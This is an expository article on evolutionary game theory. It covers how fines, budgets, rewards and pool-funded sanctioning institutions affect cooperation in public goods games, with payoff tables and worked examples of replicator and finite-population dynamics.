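# Institutional punishment and the evolution of cooperation in public goods games

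## The public goods game and how strategies spread

A public goods game models a joint effort that benefits everyone in a group, including members who contribute nothing. Each of n players decides whether to pay a fixed amount c into a common fund. The fund is multiplied by a factor r, larger than 1, and divided equally among all n players. Experimental economists run the game with volunteers and money. Evolutionary game theorists, who study how behaviour spreads when individuals copy those who do well, use equations and simulations. Both groups use the game to represent shared resources such as irrigation systems and inshore fisheries, where a household can leave the upkeep to its neighbours and still draw water or catch fish.

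A player who contributes is a cooperator, and one who contributes nothing is a defector. Defectors keep their money and still collect a share, so a population that copies its best earners tends to end with nobody contributing. A sanctioning institution, a body that the players or an outside authority set up in advance to fine defectors, might prevent this. Whether it does depends on what each player earns and how players change their behaviour in response.

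### Who shares in a contribution

Researchers use two versions of the game. In the whole-group version, every member, including the contributor, receives an equal share of the benefit from each contribution. A player who contributes c gets back rc/n, for a net loss of c(1 − r/n). In the others-only version, the benefit goes to the other n − 1 members, so the contributor loses the full c.

*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) uses five players, c = 1 and r = 3 for a whole-group game, and *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) uses the same values for an others-only game. The table gives one player's earnings at these values for each number of contributors among the other four.

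| Other contributors | Whole group: contribute | Whole group: defect | Others only: contribute | Others only: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 | 3 |

In every row, a player earns more by defecting, by 0.4 in the whole-group version and by 1 in the others-only version. Yet each player earns 2, or (r − 1)c in general, when all five contribute, and nothing when all five defect.

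The temptation that a fine has to outweigh is two and a half times as large in the others-only game, so a formula for the necessary fine in one version does not apply to the other. The whole-group game also stops being a dilemma once r exceeds n. With r = 3 and only two players, for example, a contributor gets back 1.5 for every 1 paid in. Groups can become this small in models where people may stay out of the game, which helps cooperation independently of punishment. The others-only game remains a dilemma even with two players, when it is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which each can pay c to give the other rc. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024) study the version with larger groups under that name in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*.

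### Copying in a large population

Players in these models copy others who earn more, rather than working out the best move for themselves. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that the same mathematics also describes genetic evolution, with offspring in place of imitators, but the cultural interpretation is more natural for fines and institutions.

For a very large population the standard tool is the replicator equation. If x is the share of cooperators, P_C their expected payoff and P̄ the average payoff of the whole population, then

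dx/dt = x (P_C − P̄).

A strategy spreads when it earns more than the average and declines when it earns less. The usual starting assumption is a well-mixed population, in which groups form at random from the whole population.

Without punishment the equation is easy to solve. In the others-only game a defector can expect rcx from the rest of the group and a cooperator rcx − c. The gap is c whatever the value of x, and the equation becomes

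dx/dt = −c x(1 − x).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperators decline from any starting point short of 100%. In the whole-group game the rate is c(1 − r/n) in place of c, which slows the decline without reversing it as long as r is below n. With the numbers used above, the share of cooperators falls from 99% to 1% in about 9 units of time in the others-only game and about 23 in the whole-group game. (The length of a unit depends on how often players compare earnings.)

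Average income is (r − 1)cx, so it falls from 2 to 0 as cooperators disappear. Defectors lose income too. In the others-only game, an early defector among cooperators earns 3, but a defector earns nothing when everyone defects. Defectors still always earn more than cooperators, and imitation depends only on how the two incomes compare.

### Stability, invasion and basins of attraction

A population state is stable if the population returns to it after a few players switch strategies. A strategy can invade if a few newcomers using it earn more than the residents and therefore multiply. Without punishment, defectors can invade a population of cooperators, but cooperators cannot invade a population of defectors, so universal defection is the only stable state.

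Other games have two stable states, which theorists call bistability. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) give a two-player example, the stag hunt, in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. Two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 2 each; if the players differ, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 1. If x is the share of cooperators in the population, a cooperator can expect 1 + 3x and a defector 2 + x, which are equal at x = 1/2. Above one half, cooperators earn more and their share rises to 100%; below it, they earn less and die out. The halfway point is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one, because any small deviation from it grows.

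The starting populations that lead to a given stable state form its basin of attraction. In the stag hunt, each basin covers half of the possible starting points. Punishment can turn the public goods game into a game of this kind, and then the size of full cooperation's basin matters as well as its stability. A stable state with a tiny basin is of little practical use, because a modest rise in defection would move the population out of the basin, and a population that started with few cooperators would never reach the stable state.

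### Copying in a small population

The replicator equation leaves no room for luck. Real groups are finite, and a few chance imitations can matter a good deal when only one or two people follow some strategy. For a population of M players, a common rule has player i meet a randomly chosen player j and copy j's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−s(P_j − P_i))).

Here s is the strength of imitation. A player copies someone with the same payoff with probability one half. With s = 1, a player copies someone who earns 1 more with probability 0.73 and someone who earns 1 less with probability 0.27, so mistakes are common. Mistakes become rarer as s grows, and in the limit players always copy a better earner and never a worse one.

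Imitation alone cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, since there is nobody left to copy. Modellers therefore add exploration: now and then, with a small probability μ, a player picks a strategy at random. If exploration is rare enough, each newcomer's strategy either disappears or takes over the whole population before the next newcomer arrives. Taking over in this way is called fixation. Sigmund and colleagues give the probability that a single newcomer with strategy l reaches fixation among residents with strategy k:

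ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(s Σ (P_k − P_l))).

The inner sum adds up the residents' payoff advantage as the number of newcomers rises from 1 to q, and the outer sum runs over q from 1 to M − 1. If the two strategies always earn the same, every exponential equals 1 and the probability is 1/M, the usual neutral benchmark. In a population of 100, even a strategy with no advantage therefore takes over in one of every hundred attempts on average.

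In the others-only game with r = 3, c = 1 and M = 100, defectors earn about 1.03 more than cooperators, however many cooperators there are. (The extra 0.03 arises because cooperators cannot meet themselves.) With imitation strength s = 1, a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators with probability 64%, while a lone cooperator takes over a population of defectors with probability below one in 10⁴⁴. When imitation is a hundred times weaker, these probabilities become 1.6% and 0.6%. The population then spends about 27% of its time in full cooperation, though this reflects the noise in copying far more than any benefit from cooperating.

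In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do a similar calculation for the whole-group game. They assume weak imitation and rare exploration, and find that selection favours cooperation only if r exceeds n(M − 1)/(M − n). For groups of five in a population of 100 the threshold is 5.2, well above 3, and in a very large population it falls to n. They also let the multiplier vary with the number of contributors, but only its value when everybody contributes affects the condition, so better returns for groups where only some contribute do not help. In this literature, when there are two strategies, "favours" means only that cooperators make up more than half the population on average over the long run.

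Traulsen and colleagues connect the two approaches. They show that the randomness in imitation shrinks as the population grows, and that weak imitation then reproduces the replicator equation, apart from a change in time scale. Stronger imitation changes the pace, but with two strategies, the one that earns more still spreads. The replicator equation is therefore a good guide to the direction in which a large population moves. The finite model is more reliable for the long-run fate of a small population, especially where strategies earn equal payoffs.

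### Two ways to punish

Fines change the payoffs in the table, and the models differ in who imposes them and when the punishers pay. Under peer punishment, players fine defectors after the game, at a cost to themselves for each defector they punish. If nobody defects, they pay nothing. Under pool punishment, players pay into a punishment fund beforehand and don't get the money back, even if nobody defects. Sigmund and colleagues compare pool punishment to paying towards a police force, whereas peer punishers take the law into their own hands. The first public goods experiment with punishment, Yamagishi's in 1986, used a fund, but peer punishment later became the usual design in the laboratory.

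A pool punisher contributes c to the public good and also pays an upkeep fee, γ, to the institution. A defector pays a fine, β. Models differ in how they set β. In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, it grows with the number of players who have paid into the fund, while Ishikawa and Fontanari fix it at a constant level once enough players have paid. In other work, the institution is outside the population. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies a two-player game with an outside institution that always acts and that no strategy can outcompete. That assumption removes much of the difficulty, because an institution funded by its members' fees disappears if its members do.

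The two systems differ in cost, as the values in Sigmund and colleagues' simulations show. A pool punisher pays a fee of 0.7 into the fund, which adds 0.7 to the fine on every defector, while a peer punisher spends 0.7 to take 0.7 from each defector. In an others-only group of five pool punishers, everyone earns 1.3, against 2 in a group of five peer punishers, who have nobody to punish. If a defector replaces one member, the two systems cost the same, and in both the four punishers earn 0.55 each and the defector 0.2. With one punisher facing four defectors, a pool punisher earns −1.7 and a peer punisher −3.8, while the defectors earn 0.05 each.

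So the same punisher does better than a defector in one group and far worse in another, depending on how many others punish. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) describe the general pattern for punishment by group members. When punishers are common, defection is rare and they can share the cost of punishing it, but a rare punisher faces many defectors and usually bears the cost alone.

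### When punishment is common and when it is rare

This dependence on numbers raises two separate questions, how punishment maintains cooperation once most people punish and how punishment originates among people who do not. Hauert and colleagues observed in 2007 that theorists had several explanations for the first, but that the second remained a puzzle. Answering one question can leave the other unanswered, and "full cooperation takes over" means something different in each.

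When punishment is already common in a population, everyone contributing is a stable state. If a few players stop contributing, or stop paying for punishment, they earn less than the rest and the population recovers. The size of the basin of attraction measures how much defection the population can recover from. A population of cooperators with no punishers contributes just as much to the public good, but a single defector can start its collapse.

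The test of whether punishment can spread when rare starts with a population of defectors. Under the replicator equation, a small group of punishers must be able to invade. In a finite population, exploration keeps supplying new punishers and no state is permanent, so the reasonable standard is that the population reaches full contribution from an all-defector start and spends nearly all of its time at full contribution in the long run. It is much harder for punishment to spread from rarity than to remain stable once common. In the large-population model of Ishikawa and Fontanari, where nobody can opt out of the game, a large enough fine makes a population of pool punishers stable, but the all-defector state is also stable, however large the fine.

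## How large the fine must be for everyone to cooperate

If an outside authority supplies the sanctioning institution and everyone has to play, the population contains only cooperators and defectors. The outcome then depends on whether a defector's expected fine exceeds what the defector saves by not contributing. A compulsory fee for the institution would not affect this comparison, since both types would pay it.

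### A fixed fine

In the simplest case the authority catches each defector with probability p and charges a fine of β, so a defector loses pβ on average. In the others-only game a defector saves c, and the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = (pβ − c) x(1 − x).

The term in the first brackets doesn't depend on the share of cooperators. Cooperators therefore increase from any starting share above zero until everybody cooperates if pβ is greater than c, and die out from any starting share below 100% if pβ is less than c. With c = 1 and an authority that catches one defector in four, the fine must be more than 4. In the whole-group game with five players and r = 3, a defector saves only 0.4, so a fine above 1.6 is enough at the same detection rate.

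A fine just above the threshold increases cooperation slowly. In the others-only game with c = 1, the population goes from 1% to 99% cooperators in about 9 units of time when the expected fine is 2, and in about 46 when it is 1.2.

If the authority also fines cooperators by mistake, with probability q, the fine must be larger. Deterrence then depends on the difference between the two risks, so the condition becomes (p − q)β > c. For example, an authority that catches a quarter of defectors but also fines 5% of cooperators needs a fine above 5c instead of 4c. The condition also assumes that people respond only to the average loss, so that a one-in-ten risk of losing 12 deters them as much as a certain loss of 1.2. Real people may not respond this way.

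Another, less obvious assumption is that p stays the same however many people defect. An authority with a fixed number of inspectors or a fixed budget may be able to punish one defector severely but not a whole group.

### A fixed budget

*The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, 2012) studies an institution with this limitation. It can impose fines totalling nI in a group of n players, where I is the budget per player. The defectors split the total equally, so a lone defector pays nI, but if everyone defects, each pays only I. The table shows what each defector pays in a group of five.

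| Defectors in the group | Fine for each, I = 0.25 | Fine for each, I = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.7 |

If contributing costs 1, the smaller budget makes defection a losing choice only when a single player defects. The larger budget does so when up to three players defect.

To find out which way the population moves, we need the average fine when groups form at random. Suppose k of a defector's n − 1 partners cooperate. The group then has n − k defectors, and each pays nI/(n − k). If x is the share of cooperators in the population, the expected fine is

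Σ C(n − 1, k) x^k (1 − x)^(n−1−k) · nI/(n − k),

where the sum runs over k from 0 to n − 1 and C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k cooperators among n − 1 partners. Since C(n − 1, k) · n/(n − k) = C(n, k), the binomial theorem reduces this to

I (1 − x^n)/(1 − x) = I (1 + x + x² + … + x^(n−1)).

A quicker way to derive the formula is to divide the average total of fines in a group by the average number of defectors. The institution imposes fines totalling nI in every group with at least one defector, which occurs with probability 1 − x^n, so the average total is nI(1 − x^n). The average number of defectors is n(1 − x).

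Sasaki (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation*, uses this result to write the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors as

P_C − P_D = −c + I (1 + x + x² + … + x^(n−1)).

The expected fine rises with the share of cooperators, from I when almost everyone defects to nI when almost everyone cooperates. This leaves three possibilities:

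- If I is below c/n, the expected fine is less than c at every x, and everyone ends up defecting.
- If I is above c, the expected fine is more than c at every x, and everyone ends up cooperating.
- If I lies between c/n and c, the fine is too small when cooperators are rare and large enough when they are common. Full defection and full cooperation are both stable, and a tipping point separates their basins of attraction.

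The thresholds for the total budget are c and nc. A budget of c is just enough to fine one defector the cost of a contribution, which is all it takes to stop the first defector in a cooperative population. To convert a population of defectors, the institution must be able to fine all n members of a group that amount at once. Between the two thresholds, defectors protect one another because each additional defector reduces the fine for the rest.

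With two players, c = 3 and I = 2, the payoff gap is 2x − 1, the same as in the stag hunt from the previous section.

### Where the tipping point lies

The tipping point is the value of x at which the expected fine equals c. For c = 1, it satisfies 1 + x + … + x^(n−1) = 1/I, which is easy to solve numerically. In a very large group, the left-hand side approaches 1/(1 − x), so the tipping point approaches 1 − I.

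| Budget per head, I | Cooperators needed, n = 5 | Cooperators needed, very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10% |

With five players the thresholds are 0.2 and 1, so a budget of I = 0.25 is enough to make full cooperation stable, but only against small shifts toward defection. If 10% of a fully cooperative population switches to defection, the expected fine is 1.02 and the population recovers, but if 15% switches, the expected fine is 0.93 and everyone ends up defecting. At I = 0.7, cooperation can survive a switch by more than two thirds of the population.

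A small budget per head is more effective in a larger group, since the institution can concentrate a larger total on a few defectors. Increasing group size does not lower the upper threshold, however, because when nearly everyone defects, each defector pays about I regardless of group size.

Smaller budgets are enough in the whole-group game because the temptation to defect is smaller. Sasaki and colleagues give its thresholds as c(1 − r/n)/n and c(1 − r/n), which are 0.08 and 0.4 for n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1. With these values, a budget of 0.25 puts the tipping point at 38% cooperators, compared with 89% in the others-only game. A budget of 0.7 brings full cooperation from any start that includes some cooperators.

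Under the replicator equation a population never crosses its tipping point, but in a finite population chance can carry it across in either direction. Sasaki notes that models with random fluctuations typically select the state with the larger basin in the long run. With the copying rule from the previous section and rare exploration, the strength of the incentives matters as well as the size of the basin. In a large population, the long-run outcome depends on the average payoff gap over all values of x, which is I(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) − c. For n = 5 and c = 1, cooperation therefore prevails in the long run if I exceeds about 0.44, even though at that value its basin covers only about 41% of starting points. A population of defectors may still wait a long time for this, because chance would have to raise the share of cooperators from almost zero to about 59%, and the wait grows very quickly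 with population size.

An authority that wants to escape universal defection without relying on luck therefore needs a budget above c, at least while the game is compulsory. (If players can stay out of the game, any budget above c/n is eventually enough, as a later section explains.)

### Other ways to spend the budget

Sasaki and colleagues also consider fining only one defector, who pays the whole of nI. They compare this with the old Navy, where the slowest sailor was liable to a beating. Each defector's chance of being fined is 1 in the number of defectors, so the expected fine and the thresholds are the same as before.

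Another variant covers the range between the fixed fine and the fixed budget. An officer cannot look for other offenders while writing a ticket, so punishing one defector reduces the risk for the rest. Sasaki and colleagues represent this with an expected fine of nI/(1 − h + h·n_D), where n_D is the number of defectors in the group and h, between 0 and 1, measures how long each case takes. The model becomes the fixed budget at h = 1 and the fixed fine at h = 0, where every defector pays nI regardless of how many there are.

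The lower threshold is c/n for every h, because a lone defector always pays nI. The upper threshold is c(1 − h + hn)/n, the value of I at which each member of a group of n defectors pays c. For n = 5 and c = 1, full cooperation and full defection are both stable when I is between 0.2 and 1 at h = 1, but only between 0.2 and 0.6 at h = 0.5. At h = 0 this range disappears, and any I above 0.2 leads to full cooperation.

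A fixed fine just above c still requires the capacity to impose slightly more than nc in a group where everyone defects. This is the upper threshold of the fixed-budget model, so a fixed fine does not cut the resources needed to a fifth. At h = 0, I no longer limits the total, because the institution can impose nI on each of n defectors. The advantage of a fixed fine is that the threat stays equally strong however many people defect, but an authority can only promise this if it has the capacity to carry out the threat.

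A legal cap on the fine for any one person makes less difference, provided the cap is above c. Sasaki and colleagues found in numerical tests that such caps did not change their results qualitatively. With n = 5, c = 1 and I = 0.7, for example, a cap of 1.5 affects only groups with one or two defectors and moves the tipping point from 30% to 34%. A cap below c would make full cooperation unstable at any budget.

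All of these models assume that players contribute either c or nothing. In *Cooperation and evolutionary dynamics in the public goods game with institutional incentives*, players can also contribute any amount in between. Players then contribute part or all of c at equilibrium, and some incentive schemes again produce more than one equilibrium.

### Rewards with the same budget

The institution could instead share nI among the cooperators. A lone cooperator would then receive the whole amount, while in a fully cooperative group each member would receive I. The payoff gap is the mirror image of the one for punishment:

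P_C − P_D = −c + I (1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + … + (1 − x)^(n−1)).

The thresholds are again c/n and c, but the population behaves quite differently between them. Rare cooperators receive large rewards, so they can invade a population of defectors. As cooperators multiply, the reward for each shrinks until it only just covers the cost of contributing, and their share stops growing. If their share rises above this point, defectors earn more and it falls back. The population therefore reaches a stable mixture from any start that includes both types.

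For n = 5 and c = 1, the mixture contains 11% cooperators at I = 0.25, 48% at I = 0.5 and 70% at I = 0.7. Each figure is 100% minus the tipping point for punishment at the same budget. So a budget of 0.25 spent on punishment can preserve full cooperation but can't start it. The same budget spent on rewards always attracts some cooperators, but only a few.

Rewards bring about full cooperation only when I is above c, whereas punishment needs a budget of only c/n to maintain it. The institution also has to keep paying rewards as long as people cooperate, but it imposes no fines when everyone contributes. However, rewards add to players' incomes and fines reduce them, so the cheaper way to secure cooperation may not leave people better off.

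An institution can combine the advantages of reward and punishment by rewarding cooperators while they are in the minority and punishing defectors once cooperators are the majority. For n = 5 and c = 1, the incentive under this rule is weakest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1.94I. A budget I above about 0.52 is therefore enough to bring the population to full cooperation, as long as it starts with some cooperators. Either method alone needs roughly twice that budget.

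*The dynamics of human behavior in the public goods game* (Dong, Zhang and Tao, 2016) reports that the models correctly predict which incentive is stronger, but that people in experiments do not, overall, play the strategies the models predict.

### Players who switch at random

So far, a population that reaches full cooperation stays there exactly. Now suppose that players also explore, each choosing one of the two strategies at random at rate μ. The replicator equation gains a second term:

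dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D) + μ(1/2 − x).

Biologists call this the replicator-mutator equation, with random switching acting as mutation. The new term pushes the population towards an even split. It equals −μ/2 at x = 1, so defectors reappear however large the fine is, and +μ/2 at x = 0, so cooperators reappear. Neither extreme is an equilibrium any longer. Dong, Sasaki and Zhang (2019) write in *The competitive advantage of institutional reward* that no incentive can maintain full cooperation under these conditions.

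Random switching between strategies makes the outcome less clear-cut, but it does not change the fixed fine needed if switches are equally likely in both directions. In *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) study games in which the gain from switching strategies does not depend on what others do. Each player compares the current payoff with what the other strategy would have earned, rather than imitating others. They prove that, with equally likely random switches, a player cooperates more than half the time exactly when cooperating gives the higher payoff. They do not model fines, but a fixed fine only shifts the constant payoff gap, so the condition is still pβ > c. If random switches favour cooperation, a somewhat smaller fine is enough for players to cooperate half the time, and if they favour defection, the fine has to be larger.

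A fixed budget is more complicated because it already had two stable states. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) gives the most general treatment and shows that there are either one or three equilibria when players switch only at random. A small budget produces a single stable state with less than 50% cooperation. A sufficiently large budget produces a single stable state with more than 50% cooperation, which rises with the budget but never reaches 100%. When there are three equilibria, the outer two are stable and the middle one is a tipping point.

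The effect of random switching can be drastic, as the equation shows for n = 5 and c = 1.

| Rate of random switching, μ | Stable shares of cooperators, I = 0.25 | Stable shares of cooperators, I = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% and 100% (tipping point 89%) | 0% and 100% (tipping point 30%) |
| 0.01 | 0.7% and 97% (tipping point 91%) | 2% and 99.8% (tipping point 29%) |
| 0.1 | 6% | 98% |

At I = 0.25, the cooperative state disappears once μ exceeds about 0.014, because random switching keeps producing defectors and the small budget is split among all of them. At I = 0.7, once μ exceeds about 0.07, enough players randomly switch to cooperation to push the population past its tipping point, and it ends up cooperating even if everyone defected at first. A budget barely above c/n therefore does not reliably sustain cooperation among people who sometimes experiment or make mistakes, even though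 full cooperation is stable in the theory without mutation.

Dong, Sasaki and Zhang found the same pattern in simulations of the whole-group game with four players and r = 2. With μ = 0.01, the population had two stable states under punishment over a middle range of budgets. With μ = 0.1, it had only one, and cooperation rose continuously with the budget.

In the 2025 analysis, random switching also leads punishment to sustain more cooperation than reward at large budgets, where both would otherwise bring about full cooperation. A mixture of the two falls in between. For example, with n = 5, c = 1, I = 1.2 and μ = 0.1, punishment holds cooperation at 99% and reward at 88%. When nearly everyone cooperates, an institution that punishes can direct its whole budget at the few defectors, while one that rewards must divide its budget among almost everyone. But because some defectors always remain,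 the institution that punishes never stops imposing fines, which reduce the group's income.

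## Who pays for the institution

The authority in the previous section could threaten fines from the start, whatever the players did. If players have to fund the institution themselves, some will contribute to the public good but leave the upkeep fee to others. These second-order free riders contribute as much to the public good as pool punishers, who also pay the fee, and the fines protect them just as well. As Sigmund and colleagues put it, the sanctioning system is itself a public good, so players face the same dilemma over funding it.

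### How unpaid fees bring back defection

In the others-only group of five from the first section, pool punishers each pay a fee of 0.7 and earn 1.3. A defector who replaces one of them pays 2.8 in fines and earns 0.2, so defectors cannot invade.

A cooperator in the same position earns 2. Cooperators don't pay the fee, so their expected earnings are always 0.7 higher than those of pool punishers, whoever else is in the group. Imitation therefore replaces punishers with cooperators, who grow from 1% to 99% of a large population in about 13 units of time. Average income rises because fewer people pay the fee.

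Meanwhile the fines shrink, because a defector's expected fine is 2.8z, where z is the share of pool punishers in the population. Once z falls below 36%, this is less than the 1 that a defector saves by not contributing, and defectors start to earn more than cooperators. Defectors then spread, the last punishers disappear and nobody contributes. A harsher fine for defectors postpones the collapse but can't prevent it, since cooperators never pay that fine.

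The same happens in finite populations. Sigmund and colleagues show that in a compulsory game with strong imitation and rare exploration, a single cooperator is certain to take over a population of pool punishers, and a single defector is then certain to take over the cooperators. No single newcomer can displace the defectors, so the population remains all defectors.

### Fining people who do not pay

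The natural remedy is second-order punishment, which means fining people who contribute to the public good but not to the institution. An old objection is that someone must also pay to impose these fines. People who don't pay are third-order free riders, whom someone else must punish, and so on without end.

Peer punishment can also become unstable when everyone contributes. With no defectors to punish, people who would punish act the same and earn the same as people who would not, so chance alone can replace punishers with non-punishers until defectors can return safely.

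A fund avoids this because players pay the fee before the game, so the institution can tell who has paid even in a group where everybody contributes. It also addresses the endless regress, since one fee finances both kinds of fine and nobody can support the first without supporting the second. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, also assume that a central authority, once established, has exclusive control of the incentives, which rules out free riding above the second order.

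Sigmund and colleagues fine non-payers as heavily as defectors. With the numbers above, a cooperator among four pool punishers is fined 2.8 and earns −0.8, while each punisher earns 1.3, so cooperators can no longer invade.

This solution assumes that the institution may fine people who never agreed to support it. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, call second-order pool punishment tautological because the system that establishes the rule against non-payment can't start unless people already regard non-payment as wrong. They conjecture that the first punishers could create the rule by making an example of an outsider, but they don't model this. Most models, including those in this section, assume the rule.

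Second-order fines turn the dilemma of whether to pay for punishment into a coordination game. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, illustrate this with four people who each have one token and can keep it or pay it into a fund that punishes only non-payers. If each token in the fund removes one token from non-payers, paying is better when all three others pay, and keeping the token is better when at most one other pays. If each token removes three, paying is better once two others pay. Everyone paying and nobody paying are both equilibria, so whether people pay depends on whether they expect others to pay.

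The fund may also run short of money, so its rules must set who is fined first. Ozono and colleagues tested this with groups of four over 15 rounds. In each round players could contribute up to 20 tokens to a public good and up to 9 to the fund. When a token in the fund removed one token from an offender, players supported the fund more if it fined non-payers before non-contributors, and only this order produced high contributions to the public good. A fund that fined only non-payers raised plenty of money but did little to increase cooperation. When each token removed three, the fund could afford both kinds of fine and the order no longer mattered. Fining non-payers first did not raise the groups' profits, because players kept paying into the fund after everyone had begun to contribute.

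### Sharing the bill

If a few payers could cover the cost of an institution, there is little reason for everyone to keep paying the full fee. Its payers could instead split a fixed total cost. This makes paying less of a burden, but someone who pays nothing still does better than someone who pays a little.

*Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014) compares sharing the institution's fee with second-order fines. The model uses groups of five with r = 3, c = 1 and a fee of 0.7, and one payer is enough to fund the institution. Players learn whether an institution exists before they decide whether to contribute, and many contribute only if it does. Without sharing or second-order fines, about 77% of players avoid the fee in the long run and average income is 1.3. If payers split a single fee of 0.7, avoidance falls to about 65% and average income rises to 1.65,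 but some players always avoid the fee.

If the second-order fine is larger than the fee, everyone pays the fee. Average income is still only 1.3, however, because all five players pay a full fee when one fee would cover the institution. Keeping the fine but splitting one fee among the players reduces each player's payment to 0.14 and raises average income to 1.86, close to the maximum of 2.

### A model with a minimum number of payers

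One payer may be able to hire a guard for a group of five, but hardly a police force for a town. Ishikawa and Fontanari therefore require a minimum number of payers. Their model also includes shared upkeep and second-order fines, which fall on players who contribute to the public good but not to the institution. Participation in the game is compulsory, and each contribution benefits only the other players in the group.

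In a group of n people, the institution needs at least ζn payers, where ζ is between 0 and 1. If fewer people pay, each loses the fee γ and no institution forms. If enough people pay, they split the institution's cost, γζn, equally, so each pays less as their number grows. The institution then fines every defector β and every non-paying cooperator αβ.

When groups are very large, each has nearly the same make-up as the whole population. An institution therefore exists in practically every group if the share of pool punishers, z, is above ζ, and in practically none if it is below. All players expect the same benefit from other people's contributions, so only their costs differ.

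| Strategy | Cost when z is below ζ | Cost when z is above ζ |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | 0 | β |
| Cooperator | c | c + αβ |
| Pool punisher | c + γ | c + γζ/z |

When everyone is a pool punisher, z equals 1 and each pays γζ for upkeep. This population is stable under two conditions:

- γζ < αβ. The fine for not paying must exceed a payer's share of the upkeep. Otherwise cooperators invade.
- γζ + c < β. The fine for defection must exceed the upkeep and the contribution together, because a defector saves both. Otherwise defectors invade.

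The second condition is stricter than the one for an outside authority because people can now avoid the upkeep fee by defecting. Under an outside authority, a fine that was certain to be imposed only had to exceed c.

Which condition is harder to meet depends on α. Cooperators are the greater threat to the punishers when α is below 1 − c/β, and defectors are the greater threat when α is above it. With c = 1 and β = 3, this threshold is 2/3.

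The conditions depend heavily on payers sharing the upkeep. If every payer always had to pay the full γ, the conditions would be γ < αβ and γ + c < β. In *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, Perc (2012) finds that on a lattice, where people interact only with neighbours, punishers likewise displace cooperators only when the second-order fine exceeds the unshared fee.

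The multiplier r appears in neither condition. Stability depends on what an individual would gain by switching, and switching has a negligible effect on the benefit a player receives from others. An institution can therefore be stable even if its upkeep exceeds the gain from cooperation. With r = 1.2 and c = 1, for example, full cooperation produces a gain of 0.2 per player. An upkeep share of 0.3 would leave everyone worse off than if they all defected, yet the population could still be stable.

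### A worked example

Suppose an institution needs 20% of the population to pay (ζ = 0.2) and that c = 1, β = 3, α = 0.2 and γ = 1.5. Defectors pay a fine of 3 and non-paying cooperators a fine of 0.6. If everyone pays, upkeep costs each player 0.3. Both conditions hold, since 0.3 is less than 0.6 and 1.3 is less than 3, so a population of pool punishers is stable.

The next table gives each strategy's total cost for different shares of pool punishers. The strategy with the lowest cost earns the most.

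| Pool punishers in the population | Defector | Cooperator | Pool punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 21% | 3 | 1.6 | 2.43 |
| 30% | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

If everyone else is a defector, pool punishers need to start above 20% of the population. The institution then exists, and they immediately earn more than the defectors. If everyone else is a cooperator, punishers need to start above 50%. Between 20% and 50%, the institution works, but so few people share its upkeep that paying for it costs more than the fine of 0.6 for not paying.

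In general, the starting share must exceed both ζ and a second threshold, which is γζ/(β − c) against defectors and γζ/(αβ) against cooperators. These results are for very large groups, but they are a good guide to smaller ones. For groups of ten with a minimum of two payers, Ishikawa and Fontanari calculate thresholds of 24% and 51%.

When all three strategies are present, cooperators can do more harm than defectors. In groups of 50 with a minimum of ten payers, Ishikawa and Fontanari start the population with 25% pool punishers. If 10% are cooperators and 65% defectors, the punishers take over. If 30% are cooperators and 45% defectors, the population ends up defecting, even though more people contributed at the start. Punishers gain followers from defectors but lose them to cooperators. With too many cooperators, the punishers' share falls below the minimum required for the institution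 before it reaches the level at which paying is worthwhile.

### How the institution fails

The upkeep can be too expensive, or the fine for not paying too small, for the punishers' position to be stable. The table shows the effect of changing the numbers in the example while keeping c = 1 and β = 3. "None" means that no starting share makes the position stable against that strategy.

| Change to the example | Punishers needed against defectors | Punishers needed against cooperators |
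|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 50% |
| γ = 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| γ = 2.4 | 24% | 80% |
| γ = 3.5 | 35% | None |
| α = 0.6 | 20% | 20% |
| α = 0.12 | 20% | 83% |
| α = 0.05 | 20% | None |
| α = 0.9 and γ = 12.5 | None | 93% |
| ζ = 0.05 | 5% | 12.5% |

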